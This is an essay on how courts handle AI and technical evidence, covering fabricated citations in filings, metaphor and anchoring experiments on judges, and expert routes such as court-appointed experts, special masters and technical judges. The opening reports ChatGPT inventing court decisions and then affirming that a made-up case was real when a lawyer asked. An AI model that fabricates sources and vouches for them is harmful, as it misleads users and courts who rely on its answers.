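Most judges who encounter AI in a courtroom probably do so because someone made a mistake with it. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a colleague signed and filed it. Schwartz told the judge he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. The comparison was wrong on the point that mattered, because a search engine finds documents that exist, while ChatGPT was producing likely text. Citations have a predictable form, with two names, a volume number, a court and a year, so a model can write a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real.

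The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, and the story made national news. An Advocate Magazine writer expected it to serve as a warning (*AI in the courts*), but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026).

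That is almost nineteen times as many in seventeen months, but it doesn't mean that models became less accurate. If ten times as many people use AI to write court papers and the error rate falls by half, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for them. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the database. Charlotin says the database does not track the wider use of AI in court.

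A judge's own experience has the same gap. A judge may have to hold a hearing when a lawyer doesn't check an AI tool's citations, but learns nothing about the tool when a lawyer uses it well and checks every citation, because the brief looks like any other. Failures that nobody catches are missing too, so judges mostly see the errors that are easy to detect.

The people in these cases are not typical users either. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed the database for Stanford and found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases. Pfefferkorn connected this with their reliance on free or cheap tools. According to Social Science Space, the record doesn't identify a specific model in most of the incidents up to mid-December 2025, so a judge often can't tell whether an error came from a current system or an obsolete one.

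Old error rates persist in the same way. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* stated that legal research tools which search a database before answering still hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time. That figure comes from a 2025 article reporting tests done in 2024. The library also cites a 2026 appeals court decision as an example, so the problem evidently hadn't disappeared, but the 2024 tests can't show how common it is now.

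Judges' own chambers have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. That month Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The two incidents show that chambers can miss such errors, but not how often AI-assisted drafts contain them.

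Publicity about failures seems to affect how readily courts adopt AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States. Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems, and some Chinese courts use software to draft judgments. American courts have been more cautious, which the article attributes partly to the widely publicized false citations and partly to earlier trouble with software that predicts reoffending.

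### Do judges who use AI see it differently?

The available research describes judges' opinions of AI better than it measures how accurate those opinions are. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three focus groups in 2025 in which 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court, discussed their work and AI. Several could imagine AI setting out the facts of an appeal, which a lower court has already found, but did not want it to decide who was telling the truth at a trial. One thought AI might suit a £500 dispute over a used car but not a decision to take children from their parents.

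Some of these views concern what people are owed, so no test of a model could refute them, but others are claims about capability. One judge said that AI works on "a sort of predictive basis" and so is "just not reasoning". This repeats the pattern-matcher description, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because we can't tell which legal problems a program can solve just from knowing that it predicts text. Solovey and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots matched people at legal writing and problem solving but also made errors that people don't. They also cite a representative survey in which Portuguese judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks.

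The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* summarizes interviews with a small group of judges who adopted AI early and use it to condense transcripts, organize research and put rulings into plain language. The summary treats invented citations as fairly easy to catch and bias as the harder problem. For example, a model asked for a framework for employment discrimination cases may favor employers because defense lawyers publish more commentary online. This view of the risk is more nuanced than "AI makes up cases", and it may have come from the judges' experience with AI.

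Neither the focus groups nor the interviews can confirm this, because neither was designed to compare users with similar judges who don't use AI. Judges who volunteer to try a new tool may already have known more about it. Sorting judges into users and non-users is also difficult. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence upon the Judiciary*, Loza de Siles (2025) found gaps in American courts' awareness of their own exposure to AI, so some judges who call themselves non-users may be mistaken. Researchers could test the question by asking both groups to predict how a current model will do on a set of legal tasks, then running the tasks and comparing the results with the predictions.

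Some of the early adopters also ask a chatbot for a primer on technical terms before an expert testifies. This may help them ask sharper questions, and the expert's answers may reveal a mistake about terminology. But if the judge never mentions the primer, the lawyers can't correct its mistakes.

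## Is there evidence that a comparison changes a decision?

We can't see how a court would have ruled without a misleading comparison, so any claim that the comparison changed the ruling involves some guesswork, even after a close reading of the opinion. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving two groups the same facts and changing only the comparison. But most participants have been students or people paid to take part online, and the best-known experiments are about crime rather than technology.

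### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how a fictional city should reduce crime. Everyone read a short report with the same statistics, but for half of the students it described crime as a wild beast "preying on" the city, and for the other half as a virus "infecting" it. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the statistics and only 15 picked the metaphor.

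Four online experiments tested how this might work. When the two reports differed by a single word, the gap was 71 to 54 percent. The gap disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In another version, people chose what they would investigate before giving advice. With the metaphor in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons, but with the metaphor in the last sentence there was no reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If so, a comparison should have more influence at the start of a brief than at the end.

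In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again when people picked from a list of policies. But in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce it. They ran four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions that left out phrases that might reinforce either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened".

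None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average preference for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.05 among people who read "beast", 1.09 among those who read "virus" and 1.10 among those who read "problem". In the first two experiments, people also gave their views beforehand, and reading about rising crime made them favor enforcement more, whichever word they had read. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a weak effect of the metaphor, but the fourth had a good chance of detecting one.

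In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky focused on one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014, so they reclassified it as reform. They then combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own on 526 people. In the combined data, 34.0 percent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 percent of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus group had chosen enforcement more often.

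A result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is weak evidence, even if they had a good reason to reclassify it. Their last experiment is more convincing because it offered 521 people only two policies, street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent in the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. A small effect seems more likely than none, but it is probably closer to 8 percentage points than to the original 18.

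Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because it makes the sentence less vivid as well as less metaphorical. Similarly, a judge who replaces "the model learns" with "an algorithm adjusts the weights" removes a comparison with people but also makes the sentence duller and harder to follow.

### Tools, artists and robots with names

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after advertising it as "not the product of a human mind". The Paris art collective selling it had apparently relied on code that a programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Barrat received none of the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used an invented story like this one to test whether the way an AI system is described changes whom people hold responsible.

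Half of the participants (roughly 320 in total, judging by the statistical tests) read about a human artist who used the AI as a tool. The other half read about an AI artist that acted by itself. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The test results imply differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to moderate. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines, the human artist's share was about 0.6 standard deviations lower in the second group. Overall, participants still held the human artist most responsible, followed by the curator who had chosen the picture, the technologist, and the people whose pictures had trained the system.

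The shift toward the technologist is surprising, because critics of humanlike language often worry that it lets developers blame the machine. In this experiment, such language mostly helped the person who used the system. If jurors think about damage the way these participants thought about art, describing an AI agent as independent might help the customer in a lawsuit more than the company that built the agent.

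However, the two stories differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it. If an AI system really makes more of the decisions, it is reasonable to give its user less credit. In an experiment about a restaurant fire, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky avoided this problem by keeping the event the same. Some people read that a woman "toppled the candle", and others read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

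Giving a machine a name and a voice can also change how people judge it. Adam Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator and had another simulated driver cause an unavoidable crash. People trusted a self-driving car more, and blamed it less, when it had a name, a gender and a human voice than when it drove identically without them. This is the opposite of the artwork result, where humanlike language increased the AI's share of responsibility. Perhaps the name and voice made the car seem more thoughtful, and we tend to excuse a careful driver for somebody else's mistake.

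Kate Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a small robotic bug with a mallet. People were more reluctant if they had heard its name was Frank and its favorite color was red. This shows that a story can create sympathy for a machine, but not that it led anyone to a false belief about what the machine could do.

Results about credit may not apply to blame, so an experiment about who deserves credit for a picture is a poor guide to who should pay for an accident. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. People generally gave a user more credit for a good text if the language model had been trained on the user's own earlier work. For harmful texts, such training made no significant difference to blame, except to some extent in China.

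Jurors also bring their own comparisons to court. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). About 10 percent compared AI to a tool, 10 percent to a brain, 9 percent to a search engine and 8 percent to a robot. Some of the robot metaphors mentioned the Terminator. Only 57 people called AI a thief. The share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 percent over the period.

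People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Demographics and experience with AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors raised this to 21 percent. But Cheng and colleagues did not assign the metaphors, so we can't tell whether the metaphor or the level of trust came first. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may distrust AI and call it a thief because of that loss.

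Wording may have less influence on people who know the technology. Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, argues that when companies claim, for example, that a model can "understand", they encourage readers who know little about AI to see it as an agent. Those readers would include many judges.

### What sways judges?

No published experiment appears to have given judges the same AI case with different comparisons. The closest research is about other influences that judges are supposed to ignore.

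Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment and found all five. One was a framing effect in the narrow sense psychologists use, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses. The judges seemed somewhat less prone to this than laypeople.

Judges can also be influenced by anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. In one experiment described in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a hypothetical plaintiff mentioned a television court show in which someone with a similar claim had won $415,300. Judges who read this awarded eight times as much as judges who didn't. In another experiment, judges fined a nightclub three times as much when its name was Club 11,866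 instead of Club 58. An executive's estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster might anchor a judge in the same way, even if the judge gave it little weight as evidence.

Actual cases don't always match the experiments. In hypothetical cases, judges chose sentences closer to the one they had just imposed in another case. Records from Pennsylvania showed the opposite effect. Judges who had recently sentenced someone for a very serious crime gave sentences about 25 percent shorter for lesser ones. Rachlinski and Wistrich, who is a magistrate judge, also caution that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, and that no study provides a usable estimate of how many real decisions such errors affect.

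Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, made their experiment more like a judge's ordinary work by giving 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with briefs from both sides. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than those facts. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or roughly seven judges in groups of about 16. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics.

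The results of later experiments are less clear. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries. They could barely detect any effect of precedent, and estimated that it mattered less than irrelevant facts about the defendant. But a separate experiment with 48 Chinese judges did find an effect, although the judges didn't cite the precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no sign that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sympathy may therefore matter in only some kinds of case, and we don't know what influenced the decisions in the accident case.

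### From a short paragraph to a courtroom

In the crime experiments, people read five or six sentences and nobody argued for the other metaphor. A judge reads briefs from both sides, can question the lawyers, often has to explain the decision in writing, and knows that a higher court may reverse it. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how much, if at all, a comparison would sway a judge.

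Even subjects with legal training may be poor substitutes for judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools who decided the same case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, while the students' decisions did the reverse. An AI model in the role of judge also stuck to precedent, even after researchers told it to consider the defendant's situation, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Experiments with students or chatbots could therefore make judges look more faithful to the law than they are.

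We don't know how often an opposing lawyer can undo a misleading comparison by explaining what is wrong with it, because the crime experiments never tested such an explanation. The evidence on anchoring is discouraging. Rachlinski and his co-authors wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that counter-anchors, or rival numbers, don't help, because people focus on one of the numbers available. But a lawyer's explanation can give the judge a reason to reject an analogy, which a rival number doesn't do.

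A written opinion may not reveal a comparison's influence either. The students in the first crime experiment gave the statistics as their reason, and the judges in Spamann and Kloehn's experiment gave the law. The more realistic experiments also put judges under unusual time pressure. The instructions in Spamann and Kloehn (2026) give judges 50 minutes to read the documents, decide and summarize their reasoning, with a countdown on the screen. A judge with several weeks and a law clerk might notice a bad comparison that a judge in a hurry would accept.

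### Decoration or discipline?

Legal theorists had argued about the influence of comparisons long before these experiments. Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge, regarded analogy mainly as a way of presenting a decision. On this view, a judge first decides which result would have better consequences, or which one a precedent's underlying policy supports. The judge then compares the new case to an old one that fits that result, and there is nearly always one available.

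Cass Sunstein and Emily Sherwin, both law professors, have defended analogy as a way to discipline judges' reasoning. Sunstein argues that judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that a new case resembles a settled one, and must then find a principle that explains both. Sherwin argued in 1999 that comparing a case with earlier ones makes judges consider many decisions by other people, which can correct their own biases and slow sudden changes in the law. This defense is fairly modest because it doesn't require the resemblance to prove anything. In a later book with Larry Alexander, Sherwin was more skeptical that analogy itself can constrain a judge.

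These views imply different outcomes when the comparison changes. A fair test would give every judge the same accurate facts about the technology, since a new fact could also change the mind of a judge who cares only about consequences. The crime experiments suggest a third possibility, that a comparison influences people without constraining their reasoning.

| View of analogy | Replace the comparison with an equally good one | Show that it lacks the feature the rule depends on |
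|---|---|---|
| Decoration | Same result | Same result, with a different comparison |
| Discipline | Usually the same result | The result changes if no other case supports it |
| Hidden influence | The result sometimes changes | The influence may persist |

Past cases support both sides. In *eBay*, Judge Whyte rejected the image of an army of robots, then found another comparison and ruled for eBay anyway, as Posner would expect. Judge Bibas reversed himself in *Ross* after thinking of a sculptor, but his account of why he changed his mind only modestly supports the defenders, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

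A dispute over natural gas comes closer to a test, because the same court returned to the same comparison. In *Hammonds v. Central Kentucky Natural Gas* (1934), a company had pumped gas into an exhausted underground field, and a landowner above part of the field sued for trespass. Kentucky's highest court compared the gas to a wild animal that its captor had released, so the company no longer owned it and wasn't trespassing. In 1987 the court held that a company still owns gas stored in a secure reservoir, because that gas has not escaped. This fits the defenders' prediction, since the court corrected the comparison and reached a different result. But gas storage had become an important industry by then, and a critic could say that the judges changed the rule for that reason.

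The experiments on precedent give the critics some support. Judges wrote about a precedent that had not detectably affected their decisions, as we would expect if they cited it only to justify decisions reached on other grounds. But the precedent in the 2016 experiment was deliberately weak. Judges can also follow or ignore a precedent without asking whether a new technology resembles an old one, so these experiments test analogy only indirectly.

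Researchers could test this directly by giving judges a dispute over an AI agent, with an accurate expert report in every file. One group would read a brief comparing the agent to a browser, and the other would read a brief comparing it to a hired assistant. Half of each group would also read a reply explaining where the comparison fails. If decisions were the same across the four resulting groups, that would support Posner, at least for this kind of dispute. If the reply changed decisions only when it showed that the comparison fails on a feature the legal rule depends on, that would support Sunstein and Sherwin.

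The main obstacle is recruiting enough judges. Only 32 were needed to detect an effect of 45 percentage points, but researchers would need about 1,300 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the last crime experiment, even if they compared only two groups. That is more than four times the number in the seven-country study.

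## Which ways of bringing in experts have corrected judges?

None of the crime experiments included an expert who could tell people what was wrong with the comparison. Courts can bring in experts in several ways, which differ in who picks the experts and who gets to respond to them. These differences matter because an expert can also give a judge a false belief.

| Route | Who chooses the expert | What the judge receives | Who can challenge it |
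|---|---|---|---|
| Party expert | One side | A report and sworn testimony | The other side, through cross-examination and its own expert |
| Court-appointed expert or panel | The judge, often after asking both sides for names | A report and sworn testimony | Both sides, through cross-examination |
| Special master | The judge | Proposed findings | Both sides, by objecting to the judge |
| Technical tutorial | Usually each side | A lesson, normally unsworn | The other side, in its own lesson |
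| Amicus brief | Whoever files it | Unsworn written argument | The parties, if they have time |
| Technically trained judge | Whoever appoints the court's judges | A colleague's opinion | The parties, if the court tells them what it is thinking |
| Manual or course | The organizers | General background | Nobody in the case |

### Experts who work for one side

Most experts in American courts work for one of the parties. They help most when they can measure something. In *Kadrey*, experts for both sides tested how much text Llama would reproduce, which gave Judge Chhabria a fact about the model that didn't depend on a metaphor.

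The judge has to screen these experts first. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal judge asks whether an expert's method is reliable. The judge can consider whether the theory can be tested, how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists have reviewed it and generally accept it. Evidence Rule 702 requires that the testimony help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has said explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the testimony deserved.

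Judges can only do this screening well if they can tell a good method from a bad one. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for a study published in 2001. Nearly all supported the screening role, but about half said their education had not prepared them for the scientific evidence they saw. Only about 6 percent clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable, and 4 percent understood error rates. Far more understood peer review (71 percent) and general acceptance (82 percent). Few judges could therefore examine a method themselves, though most could ask what scientists thought of it.

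An experiment from the same period supports the same conclusion. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges different versions of a psychological study. The judges were about as willing to admit a version with no control group as a sound one.

These results are about 25 years old. More recently, the federal judiciary surveyed nearly 1,000 judges about AI, and its evidence committee was still reviewing the answers in May 2026 (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*).

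### What Randall Davis told Judge Pratt

*Computer Associates v. Altai* is the clearest case of an expert correcting a court's understanding of a technology. In 1984 the programmer Claude Arney left Computer Associates for a competitor, Altai, and secretly took the source code for ADAPTER with him. ADAPTER was a component that translated a scheduling program's requests so that the program could run on three different IBM operating systems. Arney used the code to write a similar component for Altai called OSCAR, copying about 30 percent of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER.

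Nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked the copied code away and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR. It accepted that the old version infringed, which cost it $364,444. The harder question was whether the new version also infringed. The new version shared almost no code with ADAPTER but did the same job, and under *Whelan* nearly everything in a program except its overall purpose could count as protected expression.

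Judge George Pratt, who was trying the case without a jury, expected a lot of technical evidence. With both companies' consent, he appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, under Evidence Rule 706. Experts appointed under that rule must tell the parties their findings, and either side can question them before the trial and cross-examine them during it. Davis wrote a report on the programs and on the evidence of the companies' own experts, and lawyers for both sides then cross-examined him at length.

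In his 1991 opinion, Pratt set out Davis's objections to *Whelan*. One was that each module has at least one idea of its own, and that some modules are so routine that programmers write them almost automatically. Walker upheld Pratt's copyright rulings on appeal in 1992.

Davis's other objection was that a program is both a text and a behavior. The text is the code a programmer writes, and the behavior is what the computer does when it runs that code. The two can have quite different structures. For example, the instructions for printing an invoice might come first in the code but run last. Davis testified that the order of such routines in the text is "utterly irrelevant". He called it "exactly wrong technically" to treat "structure", "sequence" and "organization" as synonyms, as *Whelan* had.

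This confusion had mattered in *Whelan*. The expert had testified that both dental programs carried out their month-end tasks in nearly the same sequence. That described how the programs behaved, but it revealed very little about whether Jaslow had copied the arrangement of Whelan's text.

Davis also estimated how much each kind of similarity should count. He gave the code a weight of 1,000, the parameter lists (the information that one part of a program passes to another) and the macros 100 each, and the list of services that each component requested from the operating system 1. He gave the organization chart no weight, since its layout was obvious to anyone who knew what the program did. The weights cannot have been as precise as they look, but Pratt learned from them what an engineer would consider important. The new OSCAR had no similarity in the code, which Davis had weighted most heavily.

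Davis could not determine whether Altai had copied a significant part of the parameter lists and macros. He asked the companies' experts for more evidence but did not get enough. Computer Associates had to prove copying, so it lost on this point. An expert working for one side has less reason to admit that the evidence is insufficient. Computer Associates' own expert had spent most of his direct testimony on the old version of OSCAR, which Altai was no longer defending.

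### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

On appeal, Walker replaced *Whelan*'s rule with a three-step test:

1. **Abstraction.** The court takes the plaintiff's program apart, working up from individual instructions, through modules and groups of modules, to the overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, it removes whatever copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency requires, and material in the public domain. It also includes anything that outside circumstances dictate, such as the hardware, the other programs it must work with, or the customers' industry.
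3. **Comparison.** The court compares what remains with the defendant's program and considers how important any copied part is.

Suppose an accounting program adds a charge to overdue bills. The method of calculating the charge would be excluded because it is an idea, and checking the due date would be excluded because any sensible program does it. The file format might be excluded because the operating system requires it. An unusual, freely chosen way of dividing the work among modules might remain.

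Walker still used comparisons. He contrasted a story about Humpty Dumpty's fall with a recipe for scrambled eggs, and suggested that a program is closer to the recipe. *Whelan* had compared a program to a play, so the appeals court's comparison was still literary, but it used a text that has a practical use.

Davis deserves only part of the credit for the test. The idea of levels came from a 1930 ruling about plays, and the filtering step came from a copyright treatise. That treatise and several law review articles had already criticized *Whelan* for assuming that each program has only one idea, so a well-read judge might have rejected *Whelan* without an expert. But the point about text and behavior came from Davis, and Walker wrote that Davis's opinion had been "instrumental in dismantling the intricacies of computer science" so that the court could form a suitable rule.

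Computer Associates complained that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's personal opinions, including those on the law. Walker answered that Pratt had still made the decision. The appeals court also relaxed an older rule that only an ordinary observer's impression counted in deciding whether copying had gone too far. That rule doesn't suit computer code, which most judges and jurors cannot read. It still makes sense for a song, and Judge Bibas relied on similar reasoning when he compared headnotes in *Ross* without an expert.

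The Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023) lists the appeals courts for the Second, Fifth and Tenth Circuits among those that have adopted the test. SAS had sued a competitor over the input formats and output designs of its statistical software. The trial judge held a special hearing on which elements copyright protected, and asked both sides for evidence. World Programming showed, among other things, that an early version of the software was in the public domain. SAS did not identify which elements remained after filtering, so the judge rejected its expert's report and dismissed the case. The test worked without a court-appointed expert because the judge knew what to ask the parties.

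But Risch (2019), in *Abstraction, Filtration, and Comparison in Patent Law*, notes that some circuits have not adopted the test at all, although academics have come to regard it as essential. The court that decided *Whelan* still quoted it in September 2026. According to Digital Law Online, the test's language is also unfamiliar to the computer scientists who have to help courts apply it. Davis and four other computer scientists discussed the test's complexity in an amicus brief.

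### A panel on breast implants

A panel of experts can help when the question covers several fields. By the mid-1990s, thousands of women had sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming the implants had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system. Some juries had awarded millions of dollars, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy.

In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases, appointed four scientists: an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers for both sides questioned them on video so that courts around the country could use the testimony. The Institute of Medicine, a national scientific body, reached much the same conclusion in 1999. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had already excluded the plaintiffs'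 evidence on causation in December 1996, with help from four technical advisers.

The panel probably corrected a false belief that had already affected verdicts. That belief came from doctors and scientists who testified for the plaintiffs, not from an analogy, so the case is evidence that appointed experts can correct other experts. The panel also had large studies of women with and without implants to review. A panel would have comparable data on how much language models memorize, but not on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

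Judges seldom appoint experts. In 1993 Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center published a survey of 431 federal trial judges. Only 20 percent had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and about half of those had done so just once. The judges said few cases needed an appointed expert and that they preferred to let the parties present the evidence. They also had trouble finding neutral specialists, arranging payment, and noticing the need early enough. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice.

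This last finding is encouraging only if the judge chose a good expert. A judge or jury may treat an appointed expert's opinion as the truth, whereas a party's expert who makes a mistake usually faces an opposing expert of equal standing. Cross-examination helps, and Davis was cross-examined, but Rule 706 does not guarantee that the other side will have anyone who can find an appointed expert's mistake.

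A judge who is willing to appoint an expert may still not want one on the technology. In the Oracle case, Judge Alsup appointed an economist to estimate damages but relied on his own knowledge of programming to assess the value of nine lines of code.

### Lawrence Lessig and the browser

A special master is someone a judge appoints to do part of the court's work, such as sorting through disputed documents or proposing findings of fact. In 1997 the US government accused Microsoft of breaking a settlement by requiring computer makers to take its Internet Explorer browser along with Windows 95. The settlement allowed "integrated" products, so the case depended partly on whether the browser and Windows were one product or two.

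Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who studied the internet, to propose findings on the facts and the law. Microsoft objected, citing an email in which Lessig joked to an acquaintance at Netscape, Microsoft's main browser competitor, about having "sold my soul" by installing Internet Explorer.

The appeals court suspended the appointment in February 1998 and ended it in June, for reasons unrelated to the email. It held that Jackson could not hand over the central questions of the case to a master without the parties' consent, and that a case's complexity did not justify doing so. Lessig's proposals as master might have corrected a mistaken picture of Windows, but the appointment ended before he could make any.

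Meanwhile, Jackson announced in court that a technician had removed Internet Explorer from a computer in less than 90 seconds and that Windows still worked. Microsoft answered that the "uninstall" command removed the browser's icon but left most of its code in place, where Windows and other programs used it. Both descriptions were true. In Davis's terms, Jackson had observed the program's behavior and drawn a conclusion about its text. An expert could have explained the difference between the two in a few minutes, but Jackson would still have had to decide which mattered under the settlement.

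### Tutorials and friends of the court

In a technical tutorial, each side teaches the judge the basics of a technology before arguing about the law. Judges often hold these tutorials in patent cases. In 2018 Alsup ordered one on climate science in San Francisco and Oakland's suit against five oil companies, and sent the lawyers eight questions, including what caused the ice ages. The cities brought scientists. Chevron's lawyer accepted the conclusions of the United Nations climate panel but stressed some uncertainties, and Alsup told the other companies to say whether they disagreed.

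He dismissed the suit three months later because he thought the problem was for Congress and the president to solve, so the tutorial didn't change the result. It did show that the parties agreed about most of the science, which can keep a court from spending time on points that aren't in dispute. But the people who teach a tutorial are usually not under oath, and what they say is usually left out of the formal record, so an appeals court may have no way to trace a judge's false belief back to the lesson.

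Amicus briefs have a better record of correcting judges. EFF's description of Perplexity's software helped the appeals judges see which computer contacted Amazon, and in his *Myriad* brief, Eric Lander told the Supreme Court about DNA fragments that the lower court had overlooked. But anyone can write such a brief, and the facts in it often reach the court too late for testimony or cross-examination.

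In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), the law professor Allison Orr Larsen found that the justices often cited amicus briefs as their only source for facts that nobody had tested. One opinion stated that 88 percent of American companies check their employees' backgrounds. The figure came from a brief by an association of background-check companies, and the brief gave no source for it. Larsen also found briefs that relied on studies that were unpublished or that the group filing the brief had paid for.

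A court can check some of this. When groups sceptical of mainstream climate science offered Alsup briefs before his tutorial, he ordered them to disclose who had funded their research. Disclosure helps a judge decide which claims to examine more closely, though it doesn't settle whether they are true. Lander's brief was easier to trust because it cited published data that Myriad's lawyers could look up and dispute.

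### Engineers on the bench

European patent courts take another approach and give some of the votes to scientists and engineers. Germany's Federal Patent Court has had these technical judges since 1961. Its panels on patent validity normally have three technical judges and two lawyers. The Unified Patent Court, an international court that opened in June 2023, usually has one technical judge on a central division panel and two on an appeals panel of five. Its local divisions start with three lawyers and can add a technical judge.

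Technical judges can ask witnesses questions that a generalist would miss, and can tell their colleagues when a lawyer's comparison fails. Their corrections are hard to document because judges discuss cases in private and usually issue a single opinion. The parties can't cross-examine a judge, so a technical judge's mistake may be harder to catch than an expert witness's. German law reduces this danger by having the patent court send the parties its preliminary view before the hearing, so they can respond.

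Technical judges also have specialties, so a chemist on the bench may know little more about a language model than a lawyer does. Many of the Unified Patent Court's technical judges work part-time and also practice as patent attorneys, so the court has to keep them off cases involving their clients. Patent disputes repeatedly raise the same kind of technical question, but AI comes up in cases about contracts, privacy, speech and murder, and no country could put an engineer in every courtroom that hears them.

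### Will a new evidence rule help with AI?

American evidence rules already require an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable, but they are less clear about non-expert witnesses. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Judge Furman, who chairs the federal evidence committee, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works.

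The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to fill this gap. As first published, it would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

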